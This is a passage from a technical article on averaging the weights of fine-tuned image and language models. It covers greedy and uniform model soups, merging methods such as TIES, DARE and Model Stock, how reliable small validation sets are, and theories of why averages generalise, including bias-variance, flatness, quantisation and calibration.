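| Greedy average, models in random order | 80.79% | 51.30% |
| Learned average | 80.89% | 51.07% |
| Learned average, separate shares per layer | 81.37% | 50.87% |
| Prediction ensemble of all models | 81.19% | 50.77% |
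| Greedily chosen prediction ensemble | 81.90% | 49.44% |

The greedy recipe kept five of the 72 models and scored 0.65 points higher on ImageNet than the best single model. Under distribution shift, all the averages beat the best single model by about three points or more. The uniform average did best there, although it scored 0.41 points below the best single model on ImageNet. Selecting models on ImageNet images therefore raised ImageNet accuracy but gave up a little of the gain under shift. An ImageNet ranking is also a poor guide to accuracy on unfamiliar images. The two best single models were half a point apart on ImageNet and four points apart under shift.

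Learning the mixing coefficients helped little. With one learned coefficient per model, the average was slightly less accurate on ImageNet than the greedy average, which weights all selected models equally. Learning a separate coefficient for each layer raised accuracy about a third of a percentage point above the greedy average.

The team then tried the greedy recipe on ViT-G, a much larger image model from Google, which they fine-tuned 58 times. The recipe kept 14 of these runs, with a wide range of learning rates, loss functions and augmentations. Their average reached 90.94% on ImageNet, a record at the time, while the run with the best validation score reached 90.72%. Under distribution shift, the average scored 85.02% and that run scored 84.38%. The average also beat the 90.78% and 84.68% that the paper's headline table lists for the best run, which come from picking single runs by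 their test scores.

For each ViT-G run, the team also saved two exponential moving averages of the weights, one smoothed much more heavily than the other. Heavy smoothing usually produced the better single model, but the greedy recipe worked better with the lightly smoothed weights. Perhaps heavy smoothing removes some of the variation within each run that averaging across runs would otherwise cancel.

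Two other image models gave similar results. The greedy average of 12 runs of ALIGN, another model trained on images and captions, gained half a point on ImageNet. With 20 runs of BASIC, the gain was 0.15 points on ImageNet and 0.77 under distribution shift. Averaging 20 CLIP runs that differed only in their seed improved accuracy over a single run but did not improve calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A prediction ensemble of the same runs improved both.

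The results on text were weaker. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of BERT and three of T5 on four classification tasks, with 32 runs for each combination of model and task. The greedy average beat the best single run in 10 of the 20 combinations and tied in the other 10. The gains were 0, 0.7, 0 and 0.5 points for the base size of BERT, and 0.6, 0.8, 1.4 and 0.1 for the base size of T5. BERT's 0.7-point gain amounts to two examples, because that task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, has only 277 validation examples. The team reports validation scores and mentions no separate data for choosing which runs to average. If the same examples were used both to choose the runs and to score the result, the greedy average could not have scored below the best single run.

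The uniform average never beat the best run on these tasks and often failed badly. BERT's score for judging whether sentences are grammatical fell from 59.1 to 0, the level of chance. The learning rates in this search ranged from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, so the pool probably contained runs that had gone wrong. Even for images, the uniform average outperformed the best model only when all the models were accurate.

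### Which differences between runs help

Identical runs would gain nothing from averaging, so the ingredients need to differ in some way. Wortsman and colleagues measured the difference as the angle φ between two weight changes δ₁ and δ₂:

cos φ = (δ₁ · δ₂) / ( |δ₁| · |δ₂| )

The angle between two runs' weight changes is zero when the changes point in the same direction and 90 degrees when neither has a component along the other. In a network with two weights, for example, the changes (2, 1) and (1, 2) form an angle of about 37 degrees, while (2, 1) and (−1, 2) form a right angle.

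They compared the angle with the gain from averaging a pair, which they defined as the accuracy of the average minus the mean accuracy of the two models. If two models score 76% and 78% and their average scores 78.5%, this gain is 1.5 points, although the average beats the better model by only half a point. Larger angles generally came with larger gains. A different seed produces some angle, and different learning rates or augmentations can make it larger.

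Each run's weight change can be thought of as a part that both runs share plus a part specific to that run. Averaging preserves the shared part and shrinks the specific parts, which point in unrelated directions. When the angle between the two weight changes is wide, the specific parts make up more of each change, so averaging shrinks more of it. This helps if the specific parts are mostly accidents of training, but hurts if they contain something useful.

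Wortsman and colleagues left out runs with learning rates of 10⁻⁴ or more because loss barriers separate such models. The best averages came from pairs trained at moderate rates, while very low rates gave mediocre ones.

A related experiment tested whether a developer could skip most of a hyperparameter search. For a series of settings, such as increasing learning rates or augmentation strengths, it compared the average of the models at the two ends with the best single model in the series. The average usually performed better, with exceptions mainly involving the learning rate of 10⁻⁴. Two runs could thus replace a longer search if the developer already knows which settings are extreme but still safe.

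### Language models since 2025

Maiti, Budhiraja and colleagues (2025), in *Souper-Model*, look for useful differences in the models' scores instead of their weights. Their method needs a benchmark divided into categories, and it calculates the correlation between scores in each pair of categories across many models. On a benchmark of tool use, where models must call outside programs correctly, scores on the several kinds of multi-turn conversation had correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, so a model that is good at one tends to be good at the others. The correlation between one of these kinds and requests collected from real users was only 0.07. The method picks the best model for each weakly correlated category, tries different shares of each model in the average, in steps of 0.1, and keeps the combination with the highest overall score.

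One of their experiments comes close to the practice described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. They trained five models with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 architecture on variations of one data mixture and tested them on long documents. The other experiments, on tool use and on school mathematics in several languages, used public models from different developers.

| Models | Best single model | Plain mean of all | Plain mean of selected models | Selected models, tuned shares |
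|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five 70B runs, long documents | 27.44% | 27.44% | 27.85% | 28.0% |
| Five 8B models, tool use | 72.37% | 69.80% | 74.01% | 76.50% |
| Four 70B models, tool use | 78.56% | 68.33% | 78.40% | 80.68% |
| Four 7B models, mathematics | 50.9% | 47% | 47.8% | 51.7% |

An unweighted average of the five related runs matched the best run and scored above the runs' mean of 26.7%. Lambert and colleagues found much the same result when they averaged runs of the larger Tülu 3 model trained with different seeds. The public models differed far more in quality, and an average that included all of them scored 2.6 to 10.2 points below the best.

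The last column overstates the benefit of tuning. The benchmarks have no separate validation questions, so Maiti and colleagues chose both the models and the shares using the same scores they reported, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Their search also included equal shares, so the tuned average could not score lower than the plain mean of the selected models on the same questions. With three models, steps of 0.1 allow 36 combinations, and the highest of 36 scores will partly reflect luck. The team checked that the tuned models had not become worse at other skills, but that check doesn't measure how well they would score on new tool-use questions.

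Averages that the team did not select give a more reliable figure. About 500 single checkpoints had a mean score of 49.85% on the tool-use benchmark, while about 100 random averages had a mean of 52.75%, with slightly less spread. These means are little help in judging whether a random average would beat the best checkpoint.

In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) collected 12 publicly available fine-tuned versions of each of four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For each base model, they merged random subsets of 2 to 12 versions and scored the results on 16 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Only a quarter of the individual fine-tuned versions beat their base model, and the versions scored 1.1 points below it on average.

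Task arithmetic, which adds up the weight changes, did best among the simpler methods. Merges of two models beat the base model about half the time, merges of four 88% of the time, and merges of six or more every time. Merging all 12 gave an average gain of about one point. The paper's formula adds the changes in full, but its discussion describes the method as effectively averaging them, which would make it the plain mean.

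Hitit and colleagues also report that task arithmetic usually beat the best fine-tuned version, but this comparison is flawed because, in the same table, 9 of the 12 single versions of the smaller Qwen model outperformed the supposedly best one. The comparison with the base model is safer, and it suggests that even mediocre models contain improvements that averaging can bring out.

### TIES, DARE and Model Stock

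Several algorithms are designed to improve on the plain mean by treating individual weights differently. TIES first trims small changes to the weights, then discards those that go against the prevailing direction among the models. If three runs change a weight by +0.03, +0.02 and −0.04, the plain mean is about +0.003. TIES, as Hitit and colleagues formulate it, drops the negative change but still divides by three, which gives about +0.017.

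When runs change a weight in opposite directions, TIES drops the changes that oppose the dominant direction. This can make sense for specialists, where an opposing change may belong to a different skill. When the runs learned the same task, opposite signs more likely mean that the weight hardly matters and that each run moved it by chance. A plain mean then cancels these chance movements, while TIES keeps part of them.

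DARE sets each weight change to zero with probability p and otherwise multiplies it by 1/(1 − p), so that the expected change stays the same. With p at 0.9, a change of 0.02 becomes 0.2 one time in ten and zero otherwise. DARE-TIES does this before resolving sign conflicts between the models.

Model Stock moves the plain mean part of the way back to the base model. For N models with an average angle θ between their weight changes, the mean gets the share

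t = N · cos θ / ( 1 + (N − 1) · cos θ )

and the base model gets the rest. With four models at 60 degrees, t is 0.8. At 85 degrees it falls to about 0.28, and at 90 degrees the formula returns the base model unchanged. Model Stock thus withdraws most from averaging at the wide angles where Wortsman and colleagues saw the largest gains.

Few experiments compare these algorithms on runs of the same task. *Parameter-Efficient Checkpoint Merging via Metrics-Weighted Averaging* (Yu and Choi, 2025) compares them on checkpoints from single runs. Yu and Choi trained LoRA adapters for Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, one on mathematics and one on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Their own method weights each checkpoint by its training loss. Using the inverse of the loss has too little effect, because checkpoints late in a run have nearly equal losses. For example, losses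 of 0.50 and 0.49 give weights of 49.5% and 50.5%. The method therefore also penalises each checkpoint according to its rank among the checkpoints, and the developer tunes the strength of this penalty.

The table shows each method's best result as the relative change in score from the final checkpoint. SLERP interpolates between two models along an arc instead of a straight line.

| Method | Mathematics | Preferences |
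|---|---|---|
| Mean weighted by loss | +1.76% | +1.17% |
| TIES | +1.70% | −0.44% |
| DARE-TIES | +1.86% | −0.32% |
| SLERP | +0.33% | −0.56% |

On preferences, the plain mean gained 0.58%, half as much as the weighted mean. Every version of the three more complicated methods scored below the final checkpoint. On mathematics, the results varied too much to rank the methods. Merging the last three checkpoints with DARE-TIES gained 1.86% when weight changes were measured relative to the run's first checkpoint, but lost 1.38% when they were measured relative to its final checkpoint.

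Yu and Choi tested the weighted means and the other methods on different hardware, and the same final mathematics checkpoint solved 30.25% of the problems in one benchmark on the first system and 31.84% on the second. By comparison, the best weighted mean gained only 0.4 percentage points on their combined mathematics score. In a third experiment, on general instructions, DARE-TIES reduced the validation loss by about 2%, more than the weighted mean did, so the evidence is mixed.

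Maiti and colleagues got much worse results from TIES and DARE when they merged three 8-billion-parameter models that different developers had trained for tool use. The plain mean scored 74.01%, while TIES and two versions of DARE scored between 43.4% and 44.4% and solved none of the multi-turn conversations. On a demanding general knowledge test, scores fell from about 34% to 8%. The three models were trained on different data with different recipes, so scores might fall less when a team merges its own runs.

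In the study by Hitit and colleagues, TIES and Model Stock did no such damage, but with 12 models each method gained only 0.13 points over the base model. Both stayed very close to the base model, which was almost certain for TIES because the team multiplied the merged weight change by 0.1. Of the teams covered here, only Ociepa and colleagues tried Model Stock on checkpoints of one run, and they preferred the plain mean. A developer averaging runs of the same task has little reason to start with another method.

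### How much a small validation set can tell

Every recipe except the uniform one relies on validation scores, and many language-model teams have far fewer validation examples than the 25,000 images Wortsman and colleagues set aside. *VibeTraining-Bench* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2026), for example, gave AI agents up to 24 hours and eight GPUs to improve a Qwen base model with 9 billion parameters. For one benchmark, which tested the model on command-line tasks, the agents could check their progress on 50 validation tasks. An agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained two models and averaged them in different proportions.

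| Model | Validation tasks solved |
|---|---|
| First model | 10 of 50 |
| Second model | 10 of 50 |
| 0.25 of the first, 0.75 of the second | 12 of 50 |
| 0.30 of the first, 0.70 of the second | 5 of 50 |
| Equal mean of the first model and two checkpoints of the second run | 10 of 50 |

The agent chose the mixture that solved 12. Shifting the shares by 0.05 more than halved the score. Cohere's averages were far less sensitive to their shares, so the first thing to check is whether the difference is due to chance.

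If a model solves each task with probability p, the number it solves out of n varies from one test to the next with a standard error of

√( n · p · (1 − p) )

The standard error is about 3.0 tasks for the mixture that solved 12 and 2.1 for the one that solved 5. The standard error of the difference is the square root of 3.0² + 2.1², or about 3.7 tasks, so the difference of 7 is 1.9 standard errors. Fisher's exact test gives about an 11% chance of a difference at least this large if the two mixtures are equally good.

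The totals alone don't settle whether the second mixture was really worse. Both mixtures were tested on the same 50 tasks, so looking at the tasks where they disagreed can make the comparison sharper. If the five tasks the second mixture solved were all among the twelve the first solved, the mixtures disagreed on seven tasks, always in the same direction, and chance would produce such a one-sided result only 1.6% of the time. If the five and the twelve had no task in common, the mixtures disagreed on 17 tasks, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven 14% of the time.

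The gain over the ingredients means very little, because 12 tasks against 10 is a difference of half a standard error. Even if all three averages had the ingredients' success rate of 20%, the best of the three would be expected to solve about 12 tasks, which is what the agent found.

Individual results in this benchmark are unstable because Peng and colleagues ran each of these tasks only once, with random sampling of the model's answers. Results were similarly unstable on a software-repair benchmark, where another agent kept a model's weights fixed and changed only its instructions. The model solved 52 of 150 tasks both before and after the change, but it solved only 37 of them both times. Validation scores also predicted the final test scores poorly. Three agents submitted command-line systems that had each solved 12 of the 50 validation tasks, and these systems scored 22.4%, 13.5% and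 8.9% on the hidden test. The last did no better than the system the agents had started with. The hidden tasks came from a different source, which may explain part of this spread.

A larger evaluation set reduces noise slowly. At a success rate of 20%, the standard error of the difference between two models is 8 percentage points if each is tested on its own 50 tasks, 2.5 points with 500 tasks each and 1 point with 3,200. Testing both on the same tasks lowers the error. If two mixtures disagree on a tenth of the tasks, 1,000 shared tasks give a standard error of 1 point. Neighbouring mixtures often differ by less than 1 point, so 50 tasks cannot distinguish a share of 0.25 from one of 0.30 unless one of them is much worse.

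The more mixtures are compared on a small set of tasks, the more the best score tends to overstate that mixture's true performance. If ten models are equally good and their errors are independent, the best score is on average about 1.5 standard errors above their true level. With a true success rate of 20% on 50 tasks, the winner would appear to solve nearly 29%. Similar mixtures tend to make the same errors, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Learned mixing weights are the most prone to it, especially when each layer has its own, because they have the most values to fit.

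For a team with little validation data, equal weights are a sensible default, and the data is more useful for rejecting runs that clearly damage the average. The loss on reference answers can supplement the count of solved tasks, since it is sensitive to small changes in every answer and involves no random sampling. Repeating each task several times also reduces noise, but only adding tasks can correct for an unrepresentative selection. With any recipe, the team needs fresh questions to compare the final average with the best single run, because it chose both using the validation scores.

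## Why an average can outperform the models in it

The usual explanation, from statistics, is that an average can outperform all the runs in it because each run makes some errors that the others don't share, and averaging partly cancels them. The greedy recipe keeps a run only if it improves the average, but that rule does not explain this advantage.

Averaging two models' outputs can reduce error when the models err in opposite directions. Suppose the correct output for each of two inputs is 10. If one model outputs 12 and 9, and the other outputs 9 and 12, each has a mean squared error of 2.5. The mean of their outputs is 10.5 on both inputs, with a squared error of only 0.25. If both models had output 12 and 9, averaging would not have reduced the error.

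### Variance, covariance and distance

In *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022), Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues worked out how far this reasoning applies to averaged weights. They treat each run as a random draw because its seed, hyperparameters and training examples can all vary, and its prediction for a given input x varies with them. The bias is the correct answer minus the mean prediction over all possible runs. The variance is the mean squared difference between a run's prediction and that mean. The covariance is the mean product of two runs' deviations from the mean prediction, and it is high when runs tend to err in the same direction.

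A single run has an expected squared error of bias² + var. For the average of M runs, the expected error is

bias² + var / M + cov · (M − 1) / M + O(Δ²)

where all terms are means over the test examples. Δ is the distance in weights between the averaged model and the ingredient furthest from it, and O(Δ²) stands for a remainder that shrinks with the square of this distance. The two middle terms come from squaring the mean of M deviations, which produces M² products. M of them multiply a run's deviation by itself and contribute the variance. The other M(M − 1) multiply the deviations of two different runs and contribute the covariance.

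Suppose the variance is 4 and the covariance is 1. With five runs, the two terms add up to 4/5 + 4/5 = 1.6, compared with 4 for a single run. The sum is 1.15 with 20 runs and 1.05 with 60. In general it is 1 + 3/M, so adding runs never brings it below the covariance of 1. The first five runs already remove 2.4 of the 3 units that averaging can remove. After that, a developer gains more from making the runs less alike than from adding more of the same kind. Averaging doesn't change the bias, so if the squared bias is 2, five runs reduce the total error from 6 to 3.6.

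This formula compares the average with a typical run, not with the best one. When some runs are consistently better than others, a team can find the best by testing, and the average may beat a typical run but still do worse than the best one. The larger Tülu 3 models followed this pattern. The spread of benchmark scores is also a poor measure of the variance, because two models that both answer 60% of the questions correctly may fail on different ones. Their average could then do much better than either.

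### From averaged outputs to averaged weights

The bias, variance and covariance terms come from older work on prediction ensembles. They apply to averaged weights only if the averaged model's output is close to the mean of the ingredients' outputs. Let θ̄ be the averaged weights and d_m = θ_m − θ̄ the difference between ingredient m and the average. If this difference is small, a straight-line approximation gives the ingredient's output:

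f(θ_m) = f(θ̄) + ∇f(θ̄) · d_m + O(|d_m|²)

Here ∇f(θ̄) lists how strongly the output responds to each weight. Taking the mean over all M ingredients gives

(1/M) Σ f(θ_m) = f(θ̄) + ∇f(θ̄) · (1/M) Σ d_m + O(Δ²)

The left side is the ensemble's output. The middle term on the right vanishes because differences from a mean add up to zero. The ensemble's output therefore differs from the averaged model's only by the remainder.

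This remainder shrinks quickly as the models get closer together. In the network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn, the ensemble's factor was 3 and the averaged model's was 4 for weights (1, 3) and (3, 1). For weights (1.9, 2.1) and (2.1, 1.9), the factors are 3.99 and 4. Moving the models ten times closer together makes the gap between the two factors a hundred times smaller.

Averaging thus works best with models that predict differently but have similar weights, and these two aims conflict. Ramé and colleagues studied this conflict using OfficeHome, a dataset of everyday objects pictured in four styles. They fine-tuned an image classifier on clip art, product pictures and photographs, then tested it on artworks. Their mild hyperparameter settings used learning rates from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, while their extreme ones went up to about 3 × 10⁻⁴ and varied other hyperparameters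 more widely.

| The 20 runs | Averaged model | Prediction ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Same initial output layer, mild settings | 67.3% | 66.1% |
| Different initial output layers, mild settings | 65.0% | 67.5% |
| Same initial output layer, extreme settings | 56.6% | 64.3% |

Different output layers made the runs more varied, which helped the ensemble but hurt the averaged model. Extreme settings hurt both, partly because they produced worse models, but they hurt the averaged model far more. When two runs had very different learning rates, their predictions differed more often, but the average of their weights no longer behaved like their ensemble.

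### The second-order formula

Wortsman and colleagues took the comparison one step further and estimated the difference in loss between an averaged model and an ensemble. For two models with shares 1 − λ and λ, and the same shares in the ensemble, they derived

L_avg − L_ens ≈ ½ · λ(1 − λ) · ( −C + β² · V )

C is the second derivative of the averaged model's loss with respect to λ, which measures the loss's curvature along the line between the two models. V measures how much the two models disagree. For each input, it is the variance across possible answers of the second model's raw score minus the first model's, with each answer weighted by the averaged model's probability for it. These variances are then averaged over the inputs. β rescales the raw scores to adjust confidence, as in the learned recipe. A negative result favours the averaged model.

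As λ goes from 0 to 1, an ensemble's raw scores change linearly, while the averaged model's scores can bend. This bend is the only difference between the two methods. The loss can curve because the scores bend or because the loss is a nonlinear function of the scores. β²V is the curvature from the second source, so subtracting it from C leaves the part due to the bend.

In an equal average, ½ · λ(1 − λ) is 1/8. Suppose C is 0.8, β is 1, and every question has two possible answers, A and B. The second model's score is one unit higher than the first model's for A and one unit lower for B. If the averaged model gives one answer a probability of 95%, V is 0.19 and the difference in loss is (−0.8 + 0.19)/8, or about −0.08, so the averaged model has a lower loss than the ensemble. If it gives each answer 50%, V rises to 1 and the difference is +0.025, so the ensemble has the lower loss. Both terms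 are close to zero when the loss is nearly flat along the line and the averaged model is confident. The averaged model then has about the same loss as the ensemble but takes a fraction of the compute to run.

Wortsman and colleagues tested the formula on their fine-tuned image classifiers. Its predictions correlated strongly with the true difference in loss and mostly had the right sign. As in their comparison of angles, they had to exclude models trained at the high learning rate of 10⁻⁴, which lie far from the pre-trained weights. For these models, ensembles beat weight averages. At very low learning rates, ensembles and weight averages performed alike.

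For a language model, the formula describes the loss on the next token. A written answer is a series of next-token predictions, and a small change in one can change the text that follows. Similar losses therefore don't guarantee answers of similar quality.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Distribution shift can raise either the variance or the bias, and averaging reduces only the variance. The variance rises when the inputs look different but the correct rule for answering them stays the same, as when a classifier trained on photographs has to recognise drawings. Training makes all the runs agree on the photographs, but they can still disagree on drawings.

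Ramé and colleagues derived this link for very wide networks, which behave approximately like a standard statistical model called a Gaussian process. If the training inputs x_i have little in common with one another, the variance at a new input x is approximately

K(x, x) − (1/κ) · Σ K(x, x_i)²

where K measures how similar the network treats two inputs as being, and κ is the similarity of a training input to itself. Set K(x, x) and κ to 1. An input with one close relative in the training data, at a similarity of 0.9, has a variance of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. An input that resembles nothing in the training data has the full variance of 1, which leaves averaging much more to remove. Networks of ordinary width only roughly fit these assumptions, so the experiments matter more than the derivation.

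The main test used DomainBed, a benchmark of five image collections that each contain several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. The team trained on all domains but one, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each domain. Every run fine-tuned the same pre-trained ResNet-50 with hyperparameters drawn at random from mild ranges. The team did 20 runs for each of three random splits of the data into training and validation sets, and the largest average combined all 60 models. The table shows the mean accuracy over the five collections. In the first column, all runs started from the same random output layer. In the second, the team trained this layer on its own before fine-tuning the whole network.

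| Method | Random output layer | Output layer trained first |
|---|---|---|
| Single run with the best validation score | 64.6% | 65.6% |
| Average of checkpoints along one run | 66.6% | 67.1% |
| Prediction ensemble of 20 runs | 67.1% | 67.2% |
| Greedy average of up to 20 runs | 67.0% | 67.5% |
| Uniform average of 20 runs | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Uniform average of 60 runs | 67.1% | 68.0% |

Every form of averaging beat the single run by at least about 1.5 points. With the output layer trained first, averaging five runs reached 67.1%, a gain of 1.5 points, compared with 2.4 points for 60 runs. These diminishing returns match the formula, although the formula describes squared error rather than accuracy. Averaging 20 runs gained 3.1 points on DomainNet, the largest collection, but only 0.3 on VLCS, a collection of ordinary photographs from four sources.

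Averaging checkpoints along one run captured a large part of the gain, a useful result for teams that can't afford many runs. Ramé and colleagues compared an average of 60 checkpoints from one good run with an average of the final models from 60 separate runs, again testing on artworks. Both averages improved as more models were added, but the average of separate runs improved more.

The team also checked whether disagreement between models was the reason. For each pair of models, they divided the number of test images that only one model got wrong by the number that both got wrong. If exactly one model fails on 60 images and both fail on 40, the ratio is 1.5. The higher this ratio was among the models in an average, the more the average's accuracy exceeded their mean accuracy, and the relationship became steeper as the number of models increased. Mixing runs with three different training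 objectives raised the accuracy of a 20-run average on artworks from 67.3% to 68.4%. Mixing objectives could also help in post-training, where developers try several of them, provided that the resulting models remain close enough to be averaged.

### When every run learns the same wrong rule

Averaging doesn't help when all runs have learned a rule that fails on the new inputs. Suppose the correct answer to a question was 0 in the training data but is 1 when the model is used. Runs that learned the old rule perfectly all output 0, and so does their average, so each has a squared error of 1. Because the runs agree, the error is all bias and there is no variance for averaging to remove.

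ColoredMNIST is a set of handwritten digits coloured so that the colour usually indicates the correct class in two domains, while the relation is reversed in a third. Ramé and colleagues trained on the first two domains and tested on the third. A single run scored 10.3%, about what a classifier would get from colour alone. The average of 20 runs scored 10.6%, and the ensemble scored 9.9%.

The difference became clearer when the team used the reversed domain to choose between runs. The best single run then reached 21.5%, but the uniform average stayed at 10.6% because it included all the runs that relied on colour. Two training methods that discourage a model from using relations that vary between domains reached 58.5% and 58.9%. The experiment is small and artificial. When each of the three domains was used in turn as the test set, the weight average did slightly worse overall than the ensemble,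 perhaps because the weights of the averaged models were too far apart. But that distance can't explain why the ensemble also failed on the reversed colours.

The BERT models that ignored word order are a less artificial case. They all relied on the same shortcut, so an average of them would presumably keep it. The same applies to post-training runs that share a flaw in their data, since changing the seed or learning rate is unlikely to correct it.

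### Flat regions of the loss

Cancelling errors can't be the whole explanation, because averaged models sometimes beat ensembles of similar runs. In the ViT-G experiment by Wortsman and colleagues, a greedily chosen ensemble matched the greedy average on ImageNet. But on the five datasets with distribution shift, the ensemble scored 84.33%, about 0.7 points below the average and no better than the single run with the best validation score. Some of this difference could arise because the greedy procedure chose the members of the ensemble and the average separately, but the average's gain on these datasets did not simply come from matching the ensemble.

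An older explanation is based on flat regions of the loss, where the loss rises only slowly as the weights change. Training tends to stop near the edge of such a region, and the mean of several stopping points lies closer to the centre. A model near the centre is less likely to end up on a steep slope if new inputs shift the loss surface slightly. Izmailov and colleagues offered this explanation for stochastic weight averaging in 2018, and Cha and colleagues applied it to distribution shift in 2021.

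Ramé and colleagues raised several objections to the flatness explanation. One is that the upper bound on test error that Cha and colleagues proved has separate terms for flatness and for the shift between training and test data. A flatter solution lowers the bound by the same amount whether the shift is large or absent, so the bound gives no reason to expect flatness to help more under shift.

Their stronger evidence comes from sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that searches directly for flat regions by minimising the highest loss in the neighbourhood of the current weights. On OfficeHome, SAM reached regions about as flat as averaging along a run did, but its accuracy on artworks was lower. Combining the two methods produced flatter solutions still, without making them more accurate. Cha and colleagues had found the same pattern on DomainBed:

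| Training method | Without averaging | With averaging along the run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.3% | 66.9% |
| SAM | 64.5% | 65.5% |

SAM improved a single model by 1.2 points but made the averaged model 1.4 points worse. Ramé and colleagues found that checkpoints from a SAM run made more similar errors than checkpoints from an ordinary run, so averaging cancelled less of the error.

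These results are evidence against flatness as a sufficient explanation, but the team's measure of flatness has weaknesses. It is the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight, which can change even when the network's behaviour doesn't. For example, a network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn behaves the same with weights (2, 2) as with (4, 1), because both multiply the input by 4. With squared error and an input of 1, however, the sum is 16 for the first pair and 34 for the second. Two models with similar sums may therefore differ in the kind of flatness that matters.

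Quantisation tests more directly whether averaged weights tolerate disturbance. It rounds a trained model's weights to a few bits each, which saves memory and speeds up the model but disturbs every weight a little. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) measured the damage as the relative rise in loss, so an increase from 2.0 to 2.1 counts as 5%. They examined OLMo 2, a family of open language models whose 7-, 13- and 32-billion-parameter versions are averages of several models. The models in each average share most of their pre-training and differ in the data of a short final phase. After rounding to 3 bits, the averaged models had a smaller relative rise in loss than any of the models they were made from.

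SmolLM3, an open 3-billion-parameter assistant, is a weighted average of the model from preference training (0.9) and a checkpoint from before supervised fine-tuning (0.1). Rounding also degraded this average less than either of the two models in it, as measured by loss and by accuracy on 12 benchmarks. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues suggest that averaging helps by leading to regions where the loss is flatter. These results are some of the best evidence for the flatness explanation in large language models, though they concern rounding errors rather than unfamiliar inputs.

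Even this tolerance may have another cause. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization*, separate each checkpoint's weights into the progress that all repetitions of a run would share and random noise around it. Averaging the last checkpoints of a run reduces the noise but also brings back older, less trained weights. With shares w_d for checkpoints that are d saves old, the lag is Σ d · w_d, and the remaining fraction of the noise variance is Σ w_d². For ten checkpoints:

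| Shares | Lag, in saves | Remaining noise variance |
|---|---|---|
| Latest checkpoint only | 0 | 100% |
| Falling steadily with age | 3 | 12.7% |
| Equal | 4.5 | 10% |

In a simplified model of quantisation, the rounding error grows with the squared length of the weight vector. Noise increases this length, so removing noise reduces the rounding error. This mechanism doesn't require the averaged model to lie in a flatter region of the loss, because the calculation uses the same sensitivity to weight errors for every average. The rounding error is proportional to 1/(2^b − 1)² for b bits, so it is 25 times as large at 2 bits as at 4.

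Reducing noise should therefore matter more at 2 bits, and using recent weights should matter more at 4 bits. Wang and colleagues confirmed this on a 125-million-parameter language model that they trained from scratch, saving ten checkpoints 500 steps apart near the end of the run. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, their averages predicted text better after quantisation than models trained with either of two schedules that lower the learning rate, and the advantage was largest at 2 bits.

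The noise explanation should also apply to separate fine-tuning runs, since averaging cancels their accidental differences too. The lag doesn't apply in the same way, because an average of final checkpoints needn't include any older weights. But neither quantisation study compared separate fine-tuning runs with different hyperparameters, so their results can't show why averages of such runs do well on unfamiliar inputs. The experiments on disagreement between runs are more relevant to that question.

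### Confidence and calibration

Wortsman and colleagues found that, for the 20 CLIP runs that differed only in their seed, a prediction ensemble improved calibration but the weight average did not. A likely reason is that the two methods handle disagreement between models differently.

An ensemble becomes less confident whenever its members disagree. Suppose two models give answer A a probability of 95%, and a third gives answer B 95%. The mean of the probabilities is 65% for A. If the ensemble averages the raw scores instead, as Wortsman and colleagues did, A gets 73%. A weight average computes only one set of scores, so it has no separate predictions whose disagreement could lower its confidence.

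By the first-order expansion, these scores should still be close to the ensemble's and express about the same uncertainty. But calibration is more sensitive than accuracy to the terms the expansion omits. If averaging the weights increased the difference between the two scores by half, the model would still choose A, but with a probability of 81% instead of 73%. This may be why an averaged model can match an ensemble's accuracy without matching its calibration. Wortsman and colleagues also found that their formula predicted the difference in errors better after they chose β to calibrate the averaged model.

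Developers can make the same adjustment by multiplying all the raw scores by one number chosen on held-out data. This leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged, so accuracy stays the same when the model picks the most probable answer. The scaling can't restore the information about which inputs the ingredients disagreed on, and a number chosen on familiar inputs may be wrong for unfamiliar ones.

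The CLIP experiment is limited evidence about language models because it covers one image classifier with a fixed list of possible answers. An assistant can also express its confidence in words, which may not match its token probabilities. A developer who uses either kind of confidence, for example to decide when a person should check an answer, has to measure it separately on the averaged model.

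## Averaging models trained on different versions of the data

Averaging the weights of a model trained on data A and a model trained on data B takes little compute and might replace a third training run on both. Meta averages Llama 3 models trained on different versions of the data but has not published a comparison with a model trained on the combined data. A simple mathematical case shows when averaging should work as a replacement, and several other teams have tested whether it does.

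### A case with an exact answer

Take a model with a single weight θ. Near its lowest point, a smooth loss is roughly a parabola, so the losses on the two datasets are approximately

L_A(θ) = ½ · a · (θ − θ_A)²

L_B(θ) = ½ · b · (θ − θ_B)²

A run on A alone ends at θ_A, and a run on B alone ends at θ_B. The curvatures a and b measure how quickly each loss rises away from its optimum. Joint training minimises the sum of the two losses. The slope of this sum is a(θ − θ_A) + b(θ − θ_B), which is zero at

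θ_joint = (a · θ_A + b · θ_B) / (a + b)

Joint training therefore weights each optimum in proportion to its curvature, while the plain average weights them equally. Suppose dataset A's loss has curvature 1 and its optimum at 0, and dataset B's loss has curvature 9 and its optimum at 1. Joint training ends at 0.9, where the summed loss is 0.405 + 0.045 = 0.45. The plain average is 0.5, where the summed loss is 0.125 + 1.125 = 1.25. Dataset B contributes 1.125 of that because its loss rises nine times as fast.

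With d for the distance between the optima, the extra loss from averaging is

(b − a)² · d² / ( 8 · (a + b) )

or 64/80 = 0.8 in the example. It is zero when the curvatures are equal, however far apart the optima are. Otherwise it grows with the square of the distance.

Dataset sizes also matter. If A has three times as many examples as B, joint training gives A's mean loss three times as much weight as B's. An average with a three-quarters share for the model trained on A and a one-quarter share for the model trained on B then matches joint training, if the curvature per example is the same for both datasets.

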